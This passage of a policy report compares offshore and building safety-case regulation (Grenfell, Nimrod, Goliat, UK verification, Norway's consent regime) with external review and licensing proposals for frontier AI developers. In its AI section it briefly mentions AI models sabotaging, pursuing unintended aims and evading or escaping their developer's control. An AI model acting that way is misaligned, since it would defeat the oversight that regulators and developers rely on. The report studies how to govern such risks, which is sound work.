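Building control did not see itself mainly as an enforcer. Hoban said he was trying to "work with" the applicant, so he had not rejected the incomplete plans. Moore-Bick and colleagues identified this as a common misunderstanding in the construction industry, where people saw building control as a service to applicants instead of a means of protecting the public. The panel found it "rather disturbing" that John Allen, the manager in whose name the council issued the completion certificate, saw little point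 in rejecting incomplete plans because construction could continue anyway.

Hoban also relied on the designers. He thought the materials were suitable partly because none of the experienced professionals had suggested otherwise. He trusted Studio E and Exova from an earlier project, and was reassured when someone from Harley told him the same cladding system was on many similar buildings. He did not visit the site between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while the cladding was going up, partly because he was busy and partly because he trusted the people working there. He accepted at the inquiry that he had not been entitled to assume they had checked the materials.

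Each side could therefore take reassurance from the other. Harley expected building control to find any serious problem, while Hoban took the lack of complaints from Harley and the other firms as a sign that there wasn't one. They could have learned from the manufacturers' test documents that the panels or the insulation were unsuitable, but nobody read the documents carefully enough.

Hoban was a senior surveyor with more than 25 years at the council, but this was his first recladding of a residential tower. He told the inquiry that he had been handling 130 projects at once, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects at once’*. Overwork explains some of what he missed, but not why the contractors expected so much from a check they could see was cursory.

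### Where the evidence of reliance is strongest

| | Sign-off | What went unchecked | Evidence that people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varanus Island | State pipeline licence, with several agencies involved | Corrosion in the gas pipeline | Not established; the investigators blamed the operator and the regulators |
| Montara | Territory department's approval of the well plan and drilling programmes | Cement and caps meant to seal the well | Partial; weak oversight contributed to lax standards, but the company often ignored approved plans |
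| Nimrod | Independent adviser and project team signed off the manufacturer's work | Fire risk from a hot duct | Strong, although people already believed the aircraft was safe |
| Grenfell Tower | Council's decision on the plans and its completion certificate | Whether the panels and insulation could burn | Strong for the inspector's trust in the designers; inferred for Harley's trust in the inspector |

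The Nimrod crash is the best documented case of people accepting a conclusion they had not checked, but they trusted a manufacturer and a paid adviser. The Grenfell fire is the best example involving a public official. Neither accident followed a regulator's acceptance of a safety case, so both are indirect evidence about offshore operators.

In three of the four cases, there is better evidence that the checker relied on the people it was checking than that they relied on the checker. At Grenfell, Hoban trusted the architects and the fire engineer. On the Nimrod project, QinetiQ signed reports it had not read. At Montara, the Northern Territory department regarded PTTEP Australasia as a good operator, an opinion that Borthwick found impossible to support. Second checkers in Cymek's experiments also made less effort than first checkers, but the first checkers there were reliable, unlike those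 in these three cases.

Unlike the first checkers in those experiments, Harley apparently did take less care because someone else would check afterwards. This may be because the volunteers had one simple task that was clearly theirs, while Harley was one of several firms on a project where nobody clearly understood who was responsible for fire safety.

The sign-offs were weak in similar ways. The department at Montara knew little about the caps, and Hoban knew little about cladding. At Montara, Grenfell and on the Nimrod project, the reviewers depended on incomplete or misleading information from the people whose work they were reviewing. They also agreed to things before they had what they needed to judge them. Such reviewers would have missed nearly all the important flaws, so on the earlier calculation even a small loss of care by the operator could have cancelled the benefit of the review.

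Bills and Agostini wanted NOPSA to give each operator more support and guidance before deciding whether to accept its safety case, but the Grenfell panel thought building control had been too eager to help. Bevan Brittan's *Grenfell Tower Phase 2 Report recommended changes to building control* (2025) summarises the panel's view that building control bodies should enforce the rules, not advise applicants. The recommendations can be partly reconciled, because Hoban's mistake was to approve plans without the necessary information, and an official can explain what a good application needs and still reject a bad one.

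None of the four inquiries treated sign-off as relieving the operator or contractor of responsibility. They criticized officials as well as the companies.

### Why four accidents cannot give a rate

These accidents show that relying on a poor check can have terrible results, but they are not evidence of how often this happens or whether sign-off does more harm than good. Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out platforms that operators have run carefully for 20 years after the regulator accepted the safety case.

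Suppose a regulator has signed off 1,000 installations, and five later have serious accidents. Inquiries find that the operator had relied too heavily on the sign-off in four of the five. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on the 995 installations that nobody investigated:

- If 800 of the 1,000 operators relied too heavily on the sign-off, 4 in 800 of them had an accident, which is 0.5%. Among the other 200, one had an accident, which is also 0.5%. Relying on the sign-off made no difference.
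- If only 200 of the operators relied too heavily on it, 4 in 200 had an accident, or 2%. Among the other 800 the rate was 1 in 800, or 0.125%. Relying on the sign-off went with 16 times the risk.

An inquiry would hear the same evidence in either situation. Even the second result would not prove that the regulator should stop signing off installations, because its reviews may have prevented other accidents. The drilling rig that its owner withdrew during HSE's first round of assessments might have had a serious accident if nobody had questioned its safety case, but there was no accident for an inquiry to examine.

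Hindsight can also bias an inquiry, because investigators who know that cement failed will notice a missed pressure test, while similar omissions on wells where the cement held go unnoticed. A contractor facing blame may also exaggerate to investigators how much it trusted the inspector, and an inspector may emphasise that the contractor was responsible. At Varanus Island, litigation kept the investigators' findings from the public for almost three years.

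As a partial remedy, Bills and Agostini proposed an independent national body that would investigate near misses as well as major accidents in the oil and gas industry, without assigning blame. Near misses are more common, and witnesses might speak more freely if nobody was preparing a prosecution. But the body would still investigate only installations where something had gone wrong. To estimate how often engineers stop checking something because a regulator has signed it off, it would also need to ask the same questions at installations chosen at random.

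## How do regulators try to keep responsibility with the operator?

Regulators have tried to stop operators relying on them by making operators arrange more of the checking themselves and by wording official decisions carefully. Britain and Norway have done both offshore. Some of these changes are decades old, but there is little research on whether they make operators more careful.

### From certificates of fitness to verification

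Before Piper Alpha, an offshore installation in British waters needed a certificate of fitness. The government introduced certification in 1971, after the loss of the drilling rig Sea Gem. Potter and Holroyd, two HSE staff, write in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (2017) that the scheme copied the way classification societies survey ships. The Department of Energy appointed six organisations as certifying authorities and audited them. An operator chose one and paid it to assess whether the installation was fit for purpose.

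Newfoundland's offshore regulator, which used a similar system, said it relied on outside bodies because it was impractical to keep enough experts in government to assess such large and complex structures (C-NOPB, 1998).

A certificate of fitness came closer to an official guarantee than an accepted safety case does, because a government-appointed body had found the installation fit for use. Yet serious problems remained. Potter and Holroyd describe a floating installation that was operating without equipment to detect cracks in its critical supports. The designers had advised on this equipment, but the operator had not understood its importance.

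Lord Cullen recommended keeping certification alongside safety cases at first and letting the regulator decide its future later. After consulting, HSE replaced certification with verification. The minister Angela Eagle said in a written answer (Hansard, 1997) that the new law took effect on 30 June 1996 and that every installation had to have a verification scheme by 30 June 1998.

Under verification, the operator has to identify its safety-critical equipment, meaning anything whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. It must also set up a written scheme for independent, competent people to examine that equipment, but nobody certifies that the platform as a whole is fit. The 1996 definition in *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required the scheme to ensure that the equipment was suitable and stayed in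 good condition, with testing "where appropriate". For example, an examiner might watch a fire pump start and compare the time with the limit the operator has set.

The rules changed after HSE concluded that checks should suit the hazards of each installation. The change also made the operator responsible for the examiner's competence, which had been the regulator's concern. HSE tells its inspectors to take enforcement action against the operator if an examiner is incompetent or not independent.

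The commercial relationship changed much less. The operator still chooses and pays the verifier, as it did the certifying authority. The four main verifiers working in 2017 had all been certifying authorities, so they had the same reason as before to avoid upsetting a client, and the government no longer appointed them.

### What HSE learned about verification

HSE paid for a study of whether verification was better than certification. According to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, the researchers planned to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those certification would have had if it had continued. They could not get enough data on costs or separate the effects of verification from everything else that had changed, so they interviewed people in the industry instead and recommended improvements. The study therefore could not establish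 whether operators had become more careful.

New Zealand might offer a better comparison. Offshore companies there need a certificate of fitness unless they have a recognised verification scheme, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Certificate of fitness and verification schemes for offshore installations*. If some companies use each method, researchers could compare the condition of the two groups' equipment, although the country has few installations.

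HSE concluded from its inspections in Key Programme 3, a review of maintenance, that verification was not delivering the benefits people had expected. It later ran a pilot project to find out more. A team of specialists read an installation's safety case, verification scheme and inspection reports, looking for two or three serious hazards that the operator might be managing badly. Inspectors then visited the operator and the verifier and asked open-ended questions about how they controlled those hazards.

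Potter and Holroyd concluded from this work that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date understanding of how the equipment they checked related to the hazards in the safety case. A verifier without that understanding cannot tell whether the operator's list of critical equipment is complete, so it might test every item on the list without noticing that the list omits something critical.

They illustrated the danger of generic checks with Interocean 2, a drilling rig that sank while being moved around the time of Piper Alpha. Its stability assessment considered the kind of damage a colliding ship might do. But the towline failed and shifting cargo sheared off vents on the deck, which opened a large space inside the rig to the sea.

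Potter and Holroyd believed the pilot's method consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they gave no figures, and HSE had funded their work. In *Next Generation Verifiers*, Nawaz (2025) collected verifiers' views on what prevented them from working more proactively. He proposed new guidelines and recommended software from Lloyd's Register, a company that does verification.

The operator knows the installation best, so it makes sense for it to draw up the list that the verifier works from. But the verifier then tends to focus on what the operator listed, and may miss the hazards that the operator missed. This weakness results partly from the effort to keep responsibility with the operator.

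Verification can itself also become a source of reassurance. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, the trade association Oil & Gas UK told Parliament that such an accident was less likely in British waters because of verification.

The European Union responded to the disaster by requiring verification in all its member states' waters. It also required operators to state in their safety cases that they have considered the verifier's comments and believe their critical equipment and maintenance arrangements are suitable. This makes it harder for managers to ignore an awkward comment, because they have to take a position on it in a document the regulator will read.

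### One safety case for the life of the installation

The 1992 regulations required operators to submit an updated safety case every three years for HSE to assess and accept again. The 2005 regulations replaced this with a single safety case that lasts for the life of the installation and that the operator itself reviews every five years.

HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) gives the reasons. HSE wanted to reduce unnecessary work, make the safety case more useful to the operator and encourage continuous improvement. It also wanted to move staff from assessing documents to inspecting installations. The review illustrates the saving with a production platform that operates for 25 years:

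| Safety cases submitted | 1992 regulations | 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly updates | 6 | 0 |
| Material changes | 4 | 4 |
| Work combined with another installation | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** |

HSE thought the safety case had become a "living document" instead of "an academic exercise to satisfy the regulator". Inspectors who spent more time offshore could also prevent a culture of "paper safety", the term Haddon-Cave used for military safety cases.

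In its current guidance on these reviews, HSE expects the operator to use qualified people, including some who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. These reviewers should consult the workforce's safety representatives and consider whether new knowledge has weakened any of the safety case's arguments. The operator then has 28 days to send HSE a summary. HSE is most likely to order an extra review if it suspects the safety case no longer matches the installation.

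When an operator makes a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the safety case that the change affects, so a platform could operate for decades after a single full assessment. With fewer full assessments, managers have fewer occasions to feel reassured by the regulator, but its specialists also have fewer chances to notice a problem.

In the invented example of the fire wall, assessments every three years would probably not have helped, because HSE would have read the same two-hour figure each time. An engineer reviewing the case for the operator could have found the original test certificate in the files. But a company that did not want to know about the problem could easily choose reviewers who would not look, and its summary might give HSE little reason to be suspicious. The 2005 reform therefore works best for operators that are already conscientious.

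HSE concluded in 2020 that the reform had met its objectives, but its evidence was weak. The reduction in paperwork is clear. HSE also said it had redeployed "a significant amount of resources" to inspection and verification, but it published no figures for staff or hours. In its 2019 surveys, 20 of 21 duty holders, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to control major hazards. The question was about safety cases in general, so the answers do not show that a company's own review works better than repeated acceptance.

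The only duty holder to disagree thought that a company's whole management system controlled major hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this little weight because nobody else said anything similar. But Thompson and Taylor had made much the same complaint in 2018, 12 years after the reform took effect.

### Onshore plants: conclusions without acceptance

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) cover large chemical plants and fuel depots in Britain. Companies at the most hazardous sites must send a safety report to the environmental regulator and HSE (or ONR, at nuclear sites). Officials examine the report and send the company their written conclusions, including any weaknesses they want it to correct, but they do not accept or refuse the report.

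A company with a new site must wait for these conclusions before it starts construction and again before it starts operating. An existing plant keeps running while officials read its report. If they find its measures for preventing or limiting a major accident seriously deficient, they must prohibit the plant from operating.

Britain designed this system only partly to keep responsibility with companies. COMAH implements European law, which requires authorities to send their conclusions to companies. Barrell defended a stricter rule offshore because crews live next to the hazard.

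If a regulator issues conclusions on a safety case instead of accepting it, it can list the problems without saying that the company has passed. Managers should find this less reassuring than acceptance, but a letter with no serious criticisms may reassure them just as much.

People can become careless even when no regulator has accepted a safety case, as happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank there, and the resulting explosion and fire injured 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff had evidently got used to the fault. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling also did not work. Courts later convicted five companies. One accident cannot show whether onshore companies are more or less careful than offshore ones.

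### Norway's expressions of confidence

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, controls when companies may start work but says it does not approve what they use. An operator needs Havtil's consent to drill an exploration well, bring a platform into use, make major modifications or run a platform beyond its design life. According to Havtil's *When do operators require consent?*, consent formally expresses Havtil's confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and in line with the regulations. The company must ensure that the conditions behind that confidence continue to hold and correct any departure from them on its own initiative.

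Drilling rigs and most other mobile installations also need an acknowledgement of compliance. This began as a voluntary arrangement in 2000, partly because shipowners wanted to know in advance whether they could use a rig in Norway. Forty-three mobile installations had one in October 2024. The owner compares the rig with the regulations, lists every shortfall, and describes its organisation and management system. Havtil makes spot checks and issues the acknowledgement only after the owner has corrected all known safety-critical faults, but it tells applicants, "We never approve a facility, equipment, components, procedures or qualifications."

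An acknowledgement does not give anyone the right to start work. The operator that hires the rig still needs consent, and uses the acknowledgement to support its application.

The regulator's main explanation, in Havtil's *Who is responsible for safety*, is that only the company has the detailed knowledge, authority and resources to make sure it complies. Magne Ognedal, who then headed the regulator, argued to drilling companies in *Responsibility, not regulations, will guide industry to enhanced HSE performance* (2008) that the way to solve the industry's problems was to strengthen companies' responsibility, not to write more rules. Both explanations draw on the regulator's memory of the 1970s, when companies waited for inspectors to tell them what to fix.

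The Norwegian state is less consistent than its safety regulator in keeping responsibility with the operator. Its petroleum ministry formally approves plans to develop oil fields after receiving advice on their safety.

Some evidence suggests that applying for an acknowledgement is useful. *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, a chapter of a 2018 Norwegian government policy paper, reports that compliance improved after the system began, and that companies said applying had taught them more about the condition of their rigs. This supports the view that much of the benefit comes from preparing the application. But the evidence is partly feedback from an industry that had asked for more predictability and received it.

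One Norwegian rule goes beyond wording. Under Havtil's *Application for Acknowledgement of Compliance for certain offshore mobile facilities*, an acknowledgement, unlike a British acceptance, becomes invalid if the circumstances behind it change or if it was based on incorrect information. This gives a Norwegian rig owner a stronger reason to check its old test certificates for errors, but also a stronger reason to keep quiet about any it finds, so the rule depends on the regulator's own checks.

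### Goliat

The Norwegian approach failed badly at Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea operated by the Italian company Eni. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined Goliat as one of four case studies of the regulator's work, mostly between 2013 and 2017.

In January 2016 the regulator consented to Eni starting up the platform, on the condition that Eni and its partner Equinor could document that they had met certain requirements, including control of ignition sources (anything that could set fire to leaking gas). The regulator already knew that Eni had misclassified outstanding work and lacked a complete picture of what remained. It held a meeting where the companies described their progress, but did not ask for the documents or check that the work had been done.

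Equinor had reviewed the platform and found it very uncertain how much work remained on ignition sources. Its report became available only after the regulator had given consent, and the regulator never asked for it. Eni claimed to have corrected serious breaches when it had not. The regulator stopped production in autumn 2017, about a year and a half after the platform started up, following an inspection prompted by a report of concern about the electrical system.

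The regulator relied on Eni, much as the building inspector at Grenfell relied on the architects. By giving its consent, the regulator expressed confidence in a company that had given it good reasons for doubt.

The auditors found similar trust at Mongstad, an onshore plant run by Equinor. In 2016 the regulator knew about repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog there, but its maintenance audit covered only Equinor's management system, not the condition of the plant. A serious leak occurred later that year. Throughout the period, the regulator never fined a company for a breach and suspended operations only once.

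Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible, replied that these projects were especially demanding and did not represent the regulator's work as a whole. The auditors acknowledged that they had chosen sites that needed close attention, but said the regulator had also supervised those sites more closely than usual. Their findings are good evidence that trust failed with companies that did not take the regulator's notices seriously, the companies a regulator most needs to control. They do not show how often trust fails across the industry.

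Per-Kristian Foss, the auditor general, said in an interview reported by newsinenglish.no that the model of trusting companies to correct their faults did not work when the faults were really serious.

The regulator accepted much of the criticism. In Havtil's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision*, it promised to demand firmer documentation, check more often that companies had corrected faults, and use orders and shutdowns more often. But it kept the principle. The official interviewed in Havtil's *Honestly speaking* was asked whether the regulator had been naive, and replied that it should and must rely on companies, which own the risk, but that they had to show every day that they deserved its trust.

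### Does the wording change anything?

Havtil's careful wording has not stopped people from taking its consent to mean approval. In May 2024 the trade magazine Offshore ran the headline *Havtil approves two North Sea decommissioning programs* (2024), though the article's opening sentence correctly said Havtil had given its consent. Some British offshore workers thought HSE itself produced the safety cases, a misunderstanding that a different verb would not have corrected.

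HSE has also been inconsistent. It has warned inspectors about what acceptance means, but the evidence review attached to its 2020 report states that an accepted safety case "gives public assurance" that companies can control major hazards. A reader could reasonably take that to mean the installation is safe.

A misleading headline does little harm if the engineers who run the platform are not misled by it. The greater concern is that they might check less after an approval than after a consent, and these regulators have not published any test of whether they do. A regulator could test this cheaply by showing managers at several companies the same decision, worded on different copies as "approved", "accepted" or "no objection", and asking which assumptions in the safety case they would check again.

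For now, there is little reason to expect wording alone to do much to keep responsibility with the operator. Wording probably has more effect when a rule gives the operator something to do, as with the Norwegian acknowledgement that lapses if its facts are wrong, or the European requirement that operators respond to the verifier's comments.

### How much hold does a regulator need?

A regulator that gives up the power to accept or refuse a safety case may lose leverage over a bad operator. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a plant's pressure-relief system is too small, but cannot prove it. If the plant needs permission to start, the company loses money every day until it answers the question. If the plant is already running without needing permission, the inspector has to gather enough evidence for an enforcement notice and may have to defend it on appeal. A conscientious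 company would investigate either way, but a bad one might do so only if it could not start up otherwise.

This is a good reason to require permission before start-up, but a weaker reason to require acceptance, because the regulator would have the same leverage if it consented to a stated activity without endorsing the safety case. The regulator also loses most of this advantage once an offshore platform is running, because it then has to justify stopping production, much as it would onshore.

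A regulator that only comments still has power over a company if it can shut the plant down. *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations*, Forseth and Rosness's study of Norway's system, described the dialogue between the regulator and companies as taking place "among unequals". A company that knows an official can stop production may treat a polite question almost as an order. At Goliat, however, the regulator could withhold consent and stop production, yet Eni left serious faults uncorrected for years, probably because it did not expect the regulator to use either power.

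In 2024, Havtil rejected an application from the rig owner Shelf Drilling for an acknowledgement of compliance, according to Offshore. The acknowledgement is only an expression of confidence, but a mobile drilling rig cannot work in Norwegian waters without it.

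## What would review by an outside body do to an AI developer's responsibility?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. They publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and outside bodies have started to review some of these arguments. Depending on the arrangement, a favourable review may be only an expert's opinion or may decide whether the company can release the model. Some proposals would also let the company rely on a favourable review in court.

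Much of the new law is American. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In early December 2026, Congress was considering several competing bills but had passed none. The White House is moving faster than Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

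| What a favourable review does | Examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an opinion, with no legal effect | Reviews by METR, an American non-profit; tests by the UK AI Security Institute | In use |
| Nothing: the developer files documents, and nobody has to accept them | California's SB 53; the EU's code of practice | In force |
| Permits release | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress |
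| Makes an order blocking the model less likely | The FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act; a draft that Anthropic circulated | Bill; discussion draft; leaked draft |
| Protects the developer from some lawsuits | California's SB 813 | Introduced in 2025; did not pass that year |
| Lets a model move to its next stage inside the company | OpenAI's safety cases | Company practice |

### Reviews that only comment

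METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. In its next major report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026).

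That exchange resembles HSE's issue notes on early offshore safety cases. But HSE could refuse a case until the operator had dealt with the problem, whereas METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic could keep running the model without anyone's agreement.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, explains that Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026 covering misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment part in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But METR reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and it put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently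 ruling out misalignment".

A manager could truthfully tell colleagues that METR had agreed with the company, without mentioning that it agreed because the models had limited abilities. Developers are working hard to remove those limits, so METR's opinion offers little reassurance about the next model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, says the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification that a system is safe. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, sets out its mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The government did not make it a regulator and left release decisions to the companies.

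The tests may still reassure customers. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* notes that buyers may at first have seen the institute as reassurance, and reminds them that how an AI service behaves "still sits firmly with the deployer", the organisation that uses it. The deployer is a party that the offshore regime mostly lacks. A bank that builds a customer service system on someone else's model could rely on the developer, while the developer relies on the institute.

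Comments like these leave the developer's legal duties unchanged, but they could matter as evidence. If an injured person sued the company for negligence, the company might cite a favourable review to show that it had been careful. A critical review would help the injured person by showing that the company had been warned.

### Filing with a regulator

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

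Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a promise in its published framework violates the law. This resembles the offshore duty to follow an accepted safety case, except that nobody outside the company has to judge whether the framework is good enough and accept it. A developer that promises to test for a danger "where appropriate" takes on less legal risk than one that promises a particular test every month, so the law gives companies some reason to be vague.

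SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety part of the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models, normally by the time it releases the model. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance, and commits not to go ahead if they are unacceptable.

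Two provisions keep responsibility with the developer. Under the code's own terms, adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Commission can fine companies and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. This arrangement is close to the British system for large chemical plants.

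Filing a report may also reassure people. A developer that sends the AI Office a long report and hears nothing for six months may conclude that the office found no fault, though possibly nobody there has read it closely.

### Permission before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the evaluation. This is the American proposal closest to offshore acceptance, because the company would have to wait for approval.

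They add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the same argument, citing the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government asked OpenAI to start with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

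Clearance of this kind is harder to interpret than acceptance of an offshore safety case. The offshore regulations list what the operator must demonstrate, so a court or an inquiry can work out what HSE agreed to. When an administration lifts an informal objection, the developer may believe that experts have found the model safe, while the officials may have meant only that they had no further reason to delay it.

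### Power to block

The FRONTIER Act has become stronger over successive versions. A June 2026 draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have let the Department of Commerce suspend a model's deployment by emergency order (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). Trahan's latest version would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

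The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the use of private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". This is reasonable when the methods for testing models change every few months. But using private verifiers also separates the body that reads the evidence from the body that can stop the model, so stopping a model in time depends on how quickly a worried verifier can get an official to act.

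The SAFE AI Act would keep more of the work inside government. It would place government evaluators in AI companies, set safety standards that models must meet, and let the Secretary of Commerce block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. These duties would still apply after a model had passed its tests. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost at once.

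Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), described its aim as ensuring that safety "never depends on a company's promise". No regulator can fully achieve that, because approval involves trusting the company to do what it said it would. An offshore regulator that accepts a safety case relies heavily on the operator's promises, and an AI evaluator who approves a monitoring plan trusts the developer to carry it out.

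Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking much harder. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

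The Department of Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

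The drafts differ most in who has the burden of proof. An offshore operator has to make a convincing argument first, whereas under Anthropic's draft a model would stay available until the government proved its case. If an evaluator only suspected that a model could escape its developer's control, a licensing body could withhold permission, but a court that needed proof of imminent risk would probably not block the model.

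OpenAI has proposed a federal scheme in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce's testing body, would have to evaluate a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could release it at a deadline even if CAISI had not finished. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A company could also say that it had completed the official process even though the evaluation was unfinished.

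### Protection from liability

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, shows how review could also move liability. In the version first introduced, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models. A developer later sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certification as a defence, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour.

Supporters of independent verification organisations see the protection as an incentive to seek certification, which would be voluntary. Few companies would pay for demanding scrutiny without getting something in return. Supporters also hope that a market in verification would bring money and talent into testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that private verifiers are needed because the tests do not exist yet, and that researchers still "can't say when we've tested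 enough to call a system safe".

That last observation is a good reason to pay for research, but also a reason not to protect certified companies from lawsuits. If nobody knows how much testing is enough, a certificate cannot establish that the company took enough care. With that protection, an injured person would lose a claim because of a judgement the certifier had no reliable way to make.

A made-up example shows how the form of protection affects a company's incentives. A developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. A better monitoring system would cost $5 million a year and halve that chance.

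| Effect of certification | Chance that victims win | Expected compensation without the system | Amount the system saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $16 million | $8 million |
| Makes it harder to prove carelessness | 40% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The system prevents $10 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying from the public's point of view. It also pays for itself in lower compensation if the developer has no protection, but not under either form of protection. A protected developer might still buy it for the sake of its reputation, and a good certifier might insist on it. But whenever the developer knows about a precaution and the certifier does not, protection reduces the developer's incentive to take it.

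The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach to SB 813, much as American law treats branded medicines differently from medical devices. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text keeps this rule and makes no exception for models that have passed the government's tests, a developer whose model passed could release it but would still have to pay for an accident.

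### OpenAI as developer and approver

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that the company had adopted safety cases that year. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. These reviews are much like hold points at a nuclear site, except that OpenAI both builds the model and decides whether it can proceed.

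Because the same company builds and approves the model, its approval cannot shift any legal duty or liability to someone else. It could still lead each team to rely on the other to catch problems. The researchers who built a model might leave a doubtful result for the reviewers to find, and the reviewers might assume that the researchers would have mentioned anything serious. Something similar happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

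British nuclear licensees also review their own work, but if they reject their safety committee's advice, they have to explain why to ONR. OpenAI could do something similar without waiting for legislation, by sending any objection that its managers overrule to an outside reviewer.

OpenAI's choice of stages is sensible because an advanced model may be dangerous from the day staff begin to use it, just as an operator's installation is dangerous from the day it starts working. A rule that required permission only before public release would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

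### Which duty would survive acceptance?

Offshore, the general duties in the 1974 Act survive acceptance. AI developers have no exact equivalent in most places.

AI developers in Britain are employers, so they may owe the same duties as other employers under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, including the duty towards people outside the company. Parliament did not have AI in mind when it passed the Act, and a court might struggle to apply the duty towards outsiders if a company trained a model in London and a stranger misused it abroad. That duty also would not cover purely financial damage.

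In the United States, developers mainly face the ordinary law of negligence, which requires reasonable care and varies between states. Someone usually has to be harmed and sue before a court considers whether a developer took reasonable care. SB 53 adds a duty to follow a published framework, but a developer that follows a weak framework complies with that part of the law. If a federal statute created a permission scheme without a general duty, a developer with permission could plausibly say that it had done everything Congress asked.

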